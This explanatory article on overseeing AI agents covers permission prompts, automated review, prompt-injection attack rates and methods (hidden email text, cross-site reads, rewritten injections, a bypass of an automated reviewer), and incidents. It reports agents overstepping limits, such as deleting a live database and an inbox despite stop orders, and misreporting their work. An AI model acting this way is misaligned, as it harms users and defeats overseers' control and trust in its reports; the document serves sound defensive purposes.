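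The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so a wrong approval could not damage their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. People might read more carefully when their own files are at risk, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often programmers catch dangerous commands in their own work. The experiment is better evidence that a model can recognise obviously dangerous commands that people approve when little is at stake.

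A high catch rate also isn't enough to show that a reviewer is good, since one that blocked everything would catch 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the review wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's own staff. It missed nine of 52 real cases (17%) in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. Those cases resemble overreach more closely than planted commands do, but there are so few of them that the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

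In Anthropic's data from real use, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. But Anthropic acknowledges that most of those commands are probably harmless, so a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them. It is more telling that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off, so those users would have had no review without an automated one.

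Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. On 22 October it announced that most Claude apps on those plans would follow within about a week. This probably brings automated review to many people who don't program, but the published figures come only from Claude Code, and nobody has shown that the review works as well for tasks such as booking hotels.

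### Why people did so much better in one study

People who had to approve each action in Yan's study refused about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The number of prompts explains only part of this gap, because the testers caught only about 17% even early in their sessions, before fatigue had much time to build up.

Wording probably matters more. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount involved. Anyone can decide whether they want to add $12 of travel insurance. Reading a computer command takes expertise. A command that deletes a project may differ by a few characters from one that clears temporary files.

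The tasks also differed. Yan's participants only had to supervise, whereas the testers were doing coding work that each prompt interrupted. Seven of the 18 actions in the simulated day were bad, while each coding session had one planted command. A participant who had just refused a bad action, such as a lounge pass, had a good reason to read the next prompt.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence that people pay closer attention after a recent error, though not for long. The researchers gave 36 people six programming tasks with a coding agent. Automatic checks revealed some of the agent's errors but not others. When a hidden error came straight after a visible one, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task without errors came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but the difference remained after the researchers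 adjusted for task difficulty.

No experiment has separately varied the number of prompts, their wording and the task, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. A person booking travel would probably see prompts more like Yan's. But if the agent asks about every click, and a booking takes about two dozen clicks, the user will see the 50th prompt during the third booking.

### Approving a plan

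In Claude Code, users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual actions. A plan comes once, before the work starts, and describes things the user has an opinion about. The higher rejection rate suggests that people read plans more carefully, although they may also reject a sound plan because seeing it changed their mind.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether reviewing plans improves results. In the study, 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each step as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither. The table shows how often the final result was correct, on average and for three of the tasks.

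| Task | Neither | Plan only | Steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |
| Two currency transactions (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Changing alarms (good plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (good plan, poor execution) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

The differences in the averages are small enough to be chance, but the averages combine tasks on which the effects went in opposite directions. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent could carry out only one action per step, so nobody could succeed without editing the plan. Most people who could edit it still didn't fix it. The alarm plan was already perfect, so editing could only make it worse. The plan for the trip to Japan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people could correct this only if they were checking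 the steps.

Participants nearly always trusted the good plans, but they usually trusted the flawed ones too. On the three tasks with flawed plans, their trust matched the plan's quality in 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the task and the group. Being able to edit the plan did not improve this. He and colleagues suggest that the plans looked convincing because they were clearly structured and covered most of the request.

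The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, so current agents would make fewer of these mistakes. That could make editing less useful on average, because users would have more good plans that their edits could make worse. People would presumably still find it hard to spot a flaw in a tidy list of steps. On a web task, a user is probably better off checking the plan against a few requirements, such as the dates, the price limit and the cancellation terms, than judging whether it looks sensible. Even with a perfect plan, an agent can book the wrong room, so the user still needs to check the booking before the agent pays.

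### Watching and interrupting

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang et al., 2026) recorded 20 people doing 20 web tasks each with an agent they could pause or take over from. People stepped in when the agent made a mistake or got stuck in a loop. They also stepped in to state preferences they hadn't thought to mention, such as a brand of toothpaste, and sometimes to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo.

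Some users hardly ever intervened, some stepped in late and finished the job themselves, some kept taking turns with the agent, and some intervened early and briefly, then handed control back. Huq and colleagues trained models to predict when a user would want to step in, and people rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful. Using these predictions to time prompts could be better than asking at every step, but the models predict when users would interrupt, and users don't interrupt over errors they fail to notice.

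These tasks took two minutes or less on average, so watching to the end was easy. Longer tasks are harder to watch. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company ran three tasks at once with Magentic-UI, a web agent that shows its plan, its actions and screenshots. Many wanted to do something else while it ran, but then found the long record tiresome to catch up on. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another, a participant added side dishes to a pizza order and believed a log that listed three items, when the basket held two.

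The researchers then designed a clearer display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were also overconfident. They left 43 of 71 hidden errors unfixed, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A user's confidence in an agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent is doing well.

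### What a check is worth

The formula for deciding whether to delegate extends easily to supervision. Suppose a mistake has probability p and costs c, and a check catches a share q of mistakes before they do any harm. On average, the check saves

p × c × q

With a 5% chance of a $300 mistake, the average loss without a check is $15. A check that catches 13.6% of mistakes saves about $2 of that, and one that catches 89% saves about $13. Those two catch rates come from dangerous commands in a coding test, so they only illustrate the method. If a plainly worded prompt caught 60% of mistakes, as in Yan's study, it would save about $9.

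Checking an agent's work is worthwhile only if it saves more than the user's time is worth. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per prompt when they approved everything, which costs about 5 cents at $24 an hour. For a $300 booking, even a check that catches only 13.6% of mistakes is well worth that. For archiving emails, with a 10% chance of a 50-cent mistake, even a perfect check would save only 5 cents, about what it costs. It therefore makes sense to let the agent archive emails without asking but have it ask before booking.

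Trivial prompts also make the important ones less effective. A prompt about the $300 booking saves $2.55 if the user catches 17% of mistakes, but only 75 cents if fatigue has cut that rate to 5%. If 50 prompts about harmless clicks caused that drop, they would reduce the booking prompt's savings by $1.80 and also take about $2.70 of the user's time.

Automated review needs the user's attention only when it blocks something or prompts them. By Anthropic's figures, adding a human reviewer would raise the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%, which is worth about 9 cents on the $300 booking. But that calculation covers only mistakes that a model can detect.

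### The case against leaving review to a model

Many of the mistakes that matter to users involve preferences, which a model can't recognise unless someone has told it what the user wants. Auto mode looks mainly for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Booking a room above a nightclub is none of these if the user can cancel it. If a model approves everything that looks safe, people like the toothpaste buyers lose the chance to step in and say what they want.

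A reviewing model may also have the same blind spots as the agent. Anthropic's review ran on one of the company's own models. To keep the agent's explanations from leading the reviewer to a bad decision, Anthropic hides them, so the reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. This is sensible, but it doesn't help if both models misread the user in the same way. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the code's history. An overreaching agent makes much the same mistake. Neither of Anthropic's articles reports how often the agent and the reviewer misread the same request.

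Users may also not know that a model is making the decision. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not require approval for every action. OpenAI's Codex had a visible switch for automated review, off by default, but it covered every tool at once. ChatGPT's agent mode, which used a browser on OpenAI's computers, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail freely. Claude Code's auto mode does have a switch, and these products change quickly.

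Users who know about the review may still not see what it changes. After auto mode blocks an action, Claude normally looks for another route, and returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In coding, another route to the same result is often just as good. But if an AI travel agent worked this way, it might respond to a blocked booking by choosing a different hotel, and the user would want to know why.

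Even so, constant prompts are not a better option, given how people respond to them. Automated review can handle the searching and clicking, while the user keeps the decisions that depend on taste or would have serious consequences if wrong. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. For the hotel in Ghent, the tool could show a single, plainly worded prompt before payment.

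Standing rules can also help if they settle at least some cases in advance, such as "never read my messages" or the narrower "allow messages to this hotel, ask about anyone else". Yan suggests that agents could propose such rules based on a user's repeated decisions, for the user to confirm. For actions that are easy to undo, Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The agent could then archive an email without waiting for an answer, and a user who was watching could still stop it.

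## Dealing with pages that try to mislead the agent

Even after a user approves a sensible plan, a page that the agent reads later can mislead it. An agent looking for a hotel in Ghent might read forty pages written by strangers. A few of them may be criminals who want the user's money or data, and many more work for businesses that want a sale.

### How a page can pass for the user

A language model receives the user's request and the contents of each page together, as one long run of text and images. Developers label the parts and train the model to give the user's words more weight, but no firm barrier separates instructions to follow from material to read. Prompt injection exploits this by planting instructions in the material. An attacker has to break in to plant them in a company's private files, but on the web, posting a review or buying an advert may be enough.

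Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and may forward private messages to the attacker. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the user and can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

Agents also weaken a protection that browsers have had since 1995, which stops one website from reading another's data. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington test of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from another site. For example, an agent reading a hotel's page may be able to open the user's webmail, which the page itself can't do.

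Criminals are already trying to mislead agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. For *BrowseSafe++* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Perplexity, built 32,187 test pages around prompt injections from live websites that a working browser agent had visited over about a year. They started mainly from pages that a filter had flagged, so their collection doesn't show how common injections are.

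### How often attacks succeed

In July 2026, a company called Trajectory Labs tested coding agents that could also use a browser. It ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have led to irreversible harm, such as fraud or stolen data. Anthropic, which commissioned the test, published these success rates:

| Model | With automated review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
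| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks even without a second model checking their actions, while OpenAI's review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that otherwise worked. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios, but it paid for the comparison and chose to publish it. Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the browser, so the test left out the protections that each company builds into its browser products.

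The true success rate may be above zero even when every attack in a test fails. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) also recorded no successes in 140 multi-step browser attacks on two earlier models, and calculated that the true rate could still be as high as 2.6%. The upper limit after n failures in a row is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 0.5% for 720 attempts. This formula assumes independent attempts, but Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If every repeat gave the same result, the limit would be about 5%.

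Newer models have done well in their makers' tests. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 ten times in each of 110 browser environments. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attacks succeeded (2.64%), and with automated review none did. A safety filter handed the session to an older Claude model in only about 16% of attempts, but those attempts included 21 of the 29 successful attacks. The model named on a product is therefore not always the one reading the page. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no rate, so the 5.83% is probably out of date by an unknown amount.

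Attackers can also try more than once. On a set of attacks that the security company Gray Swan collected from public competitions, Fable 5.1's failure rate rose from 0.1% after one attempt to 1.0% after 15. The best model from another company reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

Rewriting an attack makes a much larger difference. Chen and colleagues first tried injections from live pages unchanged, then had software revise each one after every failure, for up to 64 attempts in all. They tested 1,024 tasks on each of seven models. The table shows the share of tasks on which an attack succeeded.

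| Model | Original text | After rewriting | Rewritten to change the answer | Rewritten to cause an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Five others | 0.6–4% | 79–95% | 86–98% | 59–91% |

Saban argues that the high success rates in earlier research came largely from machine-optimised wording. The table supports this, since the original wording rarely worked, but it also shows that optimised wording still works on fairly recent models, at least without a commercial product's extra safeguards. The low rates apply to careless attackers and the high rates to patient ones who can see each attempt fail and try again. Few criminals can do that to a stranger's agent, but they may be able to practise on their own copy of the same product.

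There is less evidence on consumer browsers. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reports that the security company LayerX bypassed the safeguards of several browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet. The demonstration shows that such attacks are possible but doesn't measure how often they succeed. Automated review can also be bypassed. In August, Willison (2026) drew attention to a researcher's report of an attack on Claude Code's review that worked about 80% of the time. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

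The user may see no sign of a successful attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final reply gave no hint of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read, then left it out of its summary of urgent messages. The contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so real attackers would have a harder time.

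### Small rates and millions of tasks

Suppose an agent meets hostile text on one task in 1,000 and follows it one time in 1,000. These figures are illustrative. An attack then succeeds on one task in a million, so someone who delegates five tasks a day would see one about every 550 years on average. But a provider whose agents carry out 20 million tasks a day would see about 20 successful attacks daily.

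If attackers found wording that worked 30% of the time, the 20 attacks would become 6,000. This could happen suddenly, because the same wording may work on every copy of an agent until the provider blocks it.

These assumptions also determine how much care is worthwhile. At one attack in a million tasks, the risk of losing $20,000 costs an average of 2 cents per task, while a minute of the user's time costs 40 cents at $24 an hour. At the 30% rate, the same risk costs $6 per task, far more than a minute of care. Nobody can tell a user which case applies today, so the best precautions are those that take effort only once.

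### Steering that breaks no rules

Most businesses can influence an agent without prompt injection. A booking site can tick the insurance box in advance, add a fee on the last page or warn that only two rooms are left. An agent may be better than a person at spotting the fee because it doesn't get tired of reading small print. But it may leave the insurance box ticked if it takes the quickest route to a completed booking.

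*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock shop to measure what sways shopping agents. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, based on real Amazon listings for things like toothpaste and washing machines. The researchers told the agent to choose a good product for a typical person. They made 500 versions of the page for each type of product, randomly changing the positions, prices, ratings and labels to separate the effect of each.

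For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, three of the changes had these effects:

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents were slightly less likely to choose advertised products, and low-stock labels either had no clear effect or discouraged them. But the shop's own endorsement strongly influenced them. With Claude Sonnet 4, a product given the "Overall Pick" label could cost 92% more and still sell as well as before.

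The agents' choices also depended on a product's position on the page. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, but telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and reduced the effect of the endorsement. A user who states what matters therefore gets some protection, but has to decide what matters in advance.

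Sellers can also tailor product descriptions to the agent. Allouah and colleagues gave a second model a product's details and its rivals' sales, and asked it to improve the description without inventing features. They compared 200 purchases before the change with 200 after it. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. The share didn't change reliably in three-quarters of the cases, but it rose by 23.6 points in the most extreme one.

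People also favour products near the top of a page, and the experiment had no human shoppers for comparison, so it can't show that agents are easier to steer than people. It also didn't measure whether buyers would have been less happy with what the agents chose. The models are from 2025, and their successors may have different preferences. But a popular model will probably still shop for many people, so a seller who learns its preferences can influence all those purchases at once.

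Some sellers will use agents of their own. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. Many more people chose sponsored eBooks when an AI actively recommended them in conversation than when they were placed prominently in search results. The people the AI had persuaded were not significantly less likely to keep the book when offered a choice between it and $1, so there was no clear sign of regret.

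An agent that bargains with a seller's agent can lose the user money by revealing their budget. Suppose a hotel would accept £210, but the friends' agent mentions that it can spend £250. The hotel's agent then has no reason to offer less than £250, and the friends pay £40 more than they needed to, though no one has broken a rule or exceeded a limit. The mock shop had fixed prices, so it provides no evidence on how often agents would reveal a budget. The friends can avoid the problem by setting the £250 cap on the card, leaving it out of the request and asking for the hotel's best offer. The agent may then waste time on rooms they can't afford.

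### Precautions and what they cost

| Precaution | What it protects against | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A separate browser profile | An injection that reaches the user's other accounts | A few minutes to set it up, and saved logins and history that would help the agent |
| Narrow access | Theft of data or money beyond what the task needs | The agent can't check a calendar or find an old booking by itself |
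| Trusted sites only | Pages built to attack agents | Small hotels, unfamiliar shops and perhaps the lowest price |
| Confirmation before paying or publishing | Purchases and messages the user doesn't want | Some time, and the ability to leave the agent to finish alone |

The separate profile should have no browser extensions. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how a malicious extension could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and other browsers. Leaving extensions out means losing useful ones, such as a password manager.

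A list of trusted sites gives less protection than it seems to, because reputable sites carry reviews, adverts and forum posts by strangers. It also favours large platforms, including those whose endorsements already influence agents.

Asking the user to confirm works only for actions. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, attackers were much better at changing an agent's answer than at making it act. A user asked to approve a hotel payment won't learn from the prompt that a hidden instruction led the agent to recommend that hotel. The prompt also won't stop the agent from sending data elsewhere earlier in the task, unless that step needs approval too.

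Providers can screen pages before the agent acts on them, but screening causes false alarms. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for injections, it wrongly flagged about 14% of clean pages. That would be about six of the forty hotel pages, and blocking them would hide good rooms. A small detector the researchers trained for this task wrongly flagged 1.35% of pages when it read their underlying code, or about one page in every two searches of that size. It was less accurate on simplified versions of the pages.

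A model that can recognise an attack may still follow it. In about 74% of the cases where a model followed instructions injected into a page during a task, the same model flagged that page when asked only to check it. This is a good reason for providers to run the check separately and enforce the result.

Users can apply the same idea by separating reading from acting. The friends could let an agent search any site in a browser profile with no logins or saved card, and ask it for three hotels. After choosing one, they could start a new session on the booking site, with the capped card and a confirmation before payment, and type in the hotel's name themselves. A hostile page in the first session could still spoil the shortlist, but the agent would have no accounts or card to misuse. The friends would have to delegate two tasks instead of one and be available in between to choose a hotel.

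## Checking the result, undoing mistakes and settling who pays

When an agent reports that it has booked the room in Ghent, the friends should check the hotel's records for the booking before they rely on the report. Agents sometimes report success when a task has failed, as one did in WebPageBench, and the friends would have nowhere to stay if the hotel had no reservation.

### Checking the record before the report

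The best evidence that the agent completed a task is the record other people will act on, such as the hotel's reservation page, the sent folder or the bank's list of payments. A screenshot from the agent is weaker, because it may show the page just before the booking failed. Asking the agent whether it is sure adds little, since the same model may misread the same page again.

It helps to recall the right date and price before looking. Most of the students who caught the lying calculator had an expectation to compare its answer with. For a purchase, a few minutes are enough for this routine:

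1. Reread the request and note the item, the date and the highest acceptable price.
2. Open the seller's site without using a link from the agent, and find the order. Compare the item, quantity, dates, names and address with the request.
3. Find the last day for cancelling or returning it, and put that day in a calendar.
4. Look for the payment in the bank or card app. There should be one charge, from the right seller, for the right amount. Look again a few weeks later in case the agent started a subscription.
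5. Look for side effects, such as a new membership or a change to another booking.
6. Keep the request, the receipt and the agent's log until the return period ends.

If the order is missing, the user should contact the seller before trying again, to avoid buying twice.

An email clean-up needs a different routine, because the agent may have handled thousands of items:

1. Before the agent starts, note how many messages the inbox holds and how long the service keeps deleted ones.
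2. Afterwards, open the sent folder first, since recipients may already be acting on what they received.
3. Search the trash for family names, the bank, the employer, and words such as "invoice" and "appointment".
4. Read a random sample of the messages the agent archived.
5. Check the filters and forwarding addresses. A bad filter will go on hiding new mail after the clean-up is over.
6. Restore any mistakes before the service empties the trash, then remove the agent's access.

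Random samples reveal common mistakes much better than rare ones. If the agent wrongly archived 10% of the messages, a sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of including at least one mistake. If it wrongly archived 1%, the chance is only about 40%, and the user would have to read about 300 messages to raise it to 95%. The routine therefore also includes a search for the messages whose loss would cause serious problems.

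### What users report going wrong

*Babysitting AI Agents*, the October 2026 study by Mittal and colleagues, gives some idea of what else to check. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about agents for cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect. They found 4,367 such posts describing 6,623 failures, which they sorted into 23 kinds within seven groups.

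| Group | An example from the posts | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and money | An agent got stuck in a loop and tried to stop itself 294 times | 29.0% |
| Departing from instructions or the plan | An agent changed course after the user had approved its plan | 26.8% |
| Misreporting | An agent reported updating 15 files when it had missed one | 17.3% |
| Misjudging its authority | An agent rewrote a text when the user wanted only advice | 15.7% |
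| Poor social conduct | An agent gave wrong answers with great confidence | 6.8% |
| Exposing information | An agent revealed customers' names and reservation times | 2.5% |
| Passing a check without doing the job | An agent marked support requests as resolved before customers had confirmed it | 1.9% |

Posts like these can show that a failure happens and what it looks like, but not how often it happens, because people are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about a task that went smoothly. The 4,367 posts are 2.7% of the total, but that isn't a failure rate, since one post may cover a single task or a year of use. Nearly three-quarters of the 4,367 came from three forums centred on coding, so the posts are better evidence about coding than about booking or shopping.

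Mittal and colleagues tested this limit by asking 73 experienced users which failures they had experienced. Each user judged five of the 23 kinds of failure, each illustrated by a short scenario. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was unrelated to how many of these users had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03).

Users' memories were no better a guide. Before seeing the scenarios, participants described a time when an agent had let them down, and their answers covered only 14 of the 23 kinds of failure. No one mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read about it had experienced it. Following a written routine is therefore safer than checking whatever comes to mind.

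Participants tended to rate more severe failures as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 kinds of failure). They rated failures most severe when an agent bypassed a security control or exposed private information. Only one of 14 people had experienced such an exposure, but some of the others may have had one without finding out.

Participants most commonly said they would avoid repeating a failure by changing their instructions. That may help when the request was vague, but 13% of the failures on Reddit involved agents that ignored explicit instructions, so clearer instructions won't always be enough. After an agent had misreported its work, people more often turned to checking. One programmer routinely compared the files before and after each task instead of trusting the agent's summary.

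### Trying to stop an agent

Many users notice a mistake while the agent is still making it but can't stop it. Wang and colleagues' November 2026 taxonomy sorts 695 published incidents into 12 kinds of failure, four of which concern stopping or repairing mistakes. The third column counts incidents in which the agent led and the user at most approved or observed. An incident can appear in more than one row.

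| What the user could not do | Incidents | Agent in the lead | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 | Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on all changes |
| Act in time | 60 | 54 | Another coding agent deleted a database and its backups in about nine seconds |
| Make a stop or handover work | 42 | 17 | A telecoms company's software kept sending out technicians while staff tried to stop it |
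| Repair the damage | 42 | 20 | Google's Antigravity agent erased a whole drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files |

Public reports favour dramatic incidents. The incidents also span ten years, and those with agents in the lead are mostly recent, so it is hard to separate the effect of autonomy from other changes in the products. Still, it makes sense that so many of the cases with no time to act involved an agent working alone, since nobody can read a warning, understand it and reach a stop button in nine seconds.

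Wang and colleagues argue that users can hand over authority easily but have few ways to limit it other than switching everything off. People who did regain control usually did so by a different route from the one they used to give instructions. In an early case, a German man's Alexa speaker began playing loud music at two in the morning while he was out. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and it played until the police entered the flat and unplugged it.

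### The inbox case

The best-known failure of this kind happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs AI safety research at Meta. Ahmed (2026) reports in Fortune's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue first tried the OpenClaw agent on a small "toy" inbox. The trial went well for weeks, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She then asked the agent to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

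The agent started deleting messages. A screenshot that Willison describes shows Yue asking at 6.00 p.m. what it was doing, then telling it to stop three times in the next three minutes. The agent carried on with its plan to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Yue had to run to the computer hosting the agent and shut down its processes.

Yue blamed compaction, in which the software running an agent replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary because the language model can handle only so much text at once. The real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary left out the instruction to wait. A leftover instruction to "be proactive" may also have contributed. Yue had earlier deleted all the ones she could find in the agent's settings, but wondered whether she had missed one.

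The instruction to wait was only text in a conversation, and nothing outside the model enforced it. Yue could have let the agent read messages but not delete them. Google offers that permission for Gmail, and a broader one that lets software move messages to the trash but not erase them permanently.

The trial on the toy inbox could not have revealed the problem, however long it ran, because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction. A better trial would have started with read-only access to the real inbox, then moved on to a first batch of perhaps 100 messages.

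Yue also had no reliable way to stop the agent from a phone. Typing "stop" only gave the software another message to process, and Yue needed a control that would halt it directly. Removing the agent's access on Google's account page, which works from a phone, would probably have prevented further deletions whatever the agent was doing. Users can find that page and try the agent's stop button on a harmless task before they need either.

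Accounts of the damage conflict. In *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, Landymore quotes the agent as admitting that it "bulk-trashed and archived" hundreds of emails, while Wang and colleagues record more than 200 as irreversibly deleted. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so at least some should have been recoverable if the agent's description was right. Settling the matter would require checking the trash folder rather than relying on the agent's apology.

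The agent also promised it would not happen again, and reported that it had saved a "hard rule" to show its plan and get approval first. A saved rule may survive compaction better than a chat message, but it is still an instruction to the same model, and the agent could still delete.

### What can be undone

A user can often make an action reversible by choosing how the agent carries it out. Egbon (2026) warns in *Claude can help manage your email inbox* against letting the AI send messages without approval. An agent that only writes drafts saves most of the typing, and the user can easily delete a bad draft.

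| Safeguard | What it lets the user undo | When it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | The whole message | Once someone sends it |
| Delayed sending | A message sent by mistake | After 30 seconds at most in Gmail |
| Trash folder | Deleted messages or files | When the service empties it, or if a command bypasses it |
| Backup | Deleted or altered files | If the agent can delete the backup too |
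| Free cancellation | A booking | At the deadline in the terms |
| Cooling-off period | Most goods bought online in the UK and EU | 14 days after delivery |
| Transaction log | Nothing by itself, but it shows what to reverse | If it is incomplete or the agent can edit it |

In the UK and EU, a shopper can return most goods bought online without giving a reason, but this cooling-off right doesn't cover hotel rooms or events on fixed dates, so the friends going to Ghent would depend on the hotel's cancellation terms. Since 19 June 2026, EU law has required online sellers to offer a clearly labelled function for withdrawing from a contract where the right applies. The United States has no general right to return online purchases. Its federal three-day cooling-off rule covers sales made in places such as the buyer's home, so an American shopper usually relies on the shop's policy.

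Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can add an undo button afterwards, because undoing an action depends on what the action left intact. The Antigravity agent's command skipped the recycle bin, so there was nothing to restore. In another case, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not put them back. Nor can anyone take back a message someone has read or a friend's date of birth that a stranger now has. Checking actions like these helps only if it happens before the agent acts.

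When something goes wrong, the user should stop the agent, remove its access and save its log, then deal with the mistakes by hand, starting with the one with the earliest deadline. Asking the agent to repair the damage is risky because the repair is a new task with the same access, and on a disk it may overwrite the data that recovery software needs.

### Who is legally responsible

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes that existing US law cannot hold an agent responsible, so the loss falls on a person or a company. Kate Crawford, a researcher whom Ahmed quotes, calls it "accountability laundering" when companies blame the algorithm.

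In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested in effect that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after travel. The tribunal called the airline's argument "a remarkable submission", held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

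The ruling comes from a small-claims body and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned a seller's chatbot, not a buyer's agent. The same reasoning that makes a company responsible for what its software tells customers may make a customer responsible for what their agent tells a company.

US statutes on electronic contracts also support holding the user responsible. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", who is ordinarily the user. The Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's Assistant as a tool fits this view, although that case was about hacking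 law.

Under the 1999 act, an individual who makes a mistake with a seller's automated system can cancel the purchase if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The individual must also report it promptly, return the goods as the seller asks and not have benefited from them. But most checkouts give that chance by showing a summary before payment. It is also unclear whether an error by the user's software counts as the user's own.

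US law limits a customer's loss from unauthorised credit card payments to $50. The limit for debit cards is also $50 if the customer reports the loss within two business days of discovering it, but it rises with delay. Both sets of rules define an unauthorised payment as one made by another person who had no authority to make it. A payment by an agent that had the user's permission to pay doesn't obviously fit that definition. If the agent is a tool, the user made the payment, and if it counts as the provider acting for the user, the user gave the provider the card. The user would have a stronger claim if a criminal hijacked the agent through prompt injection, because the criminal looks much more like a thief.

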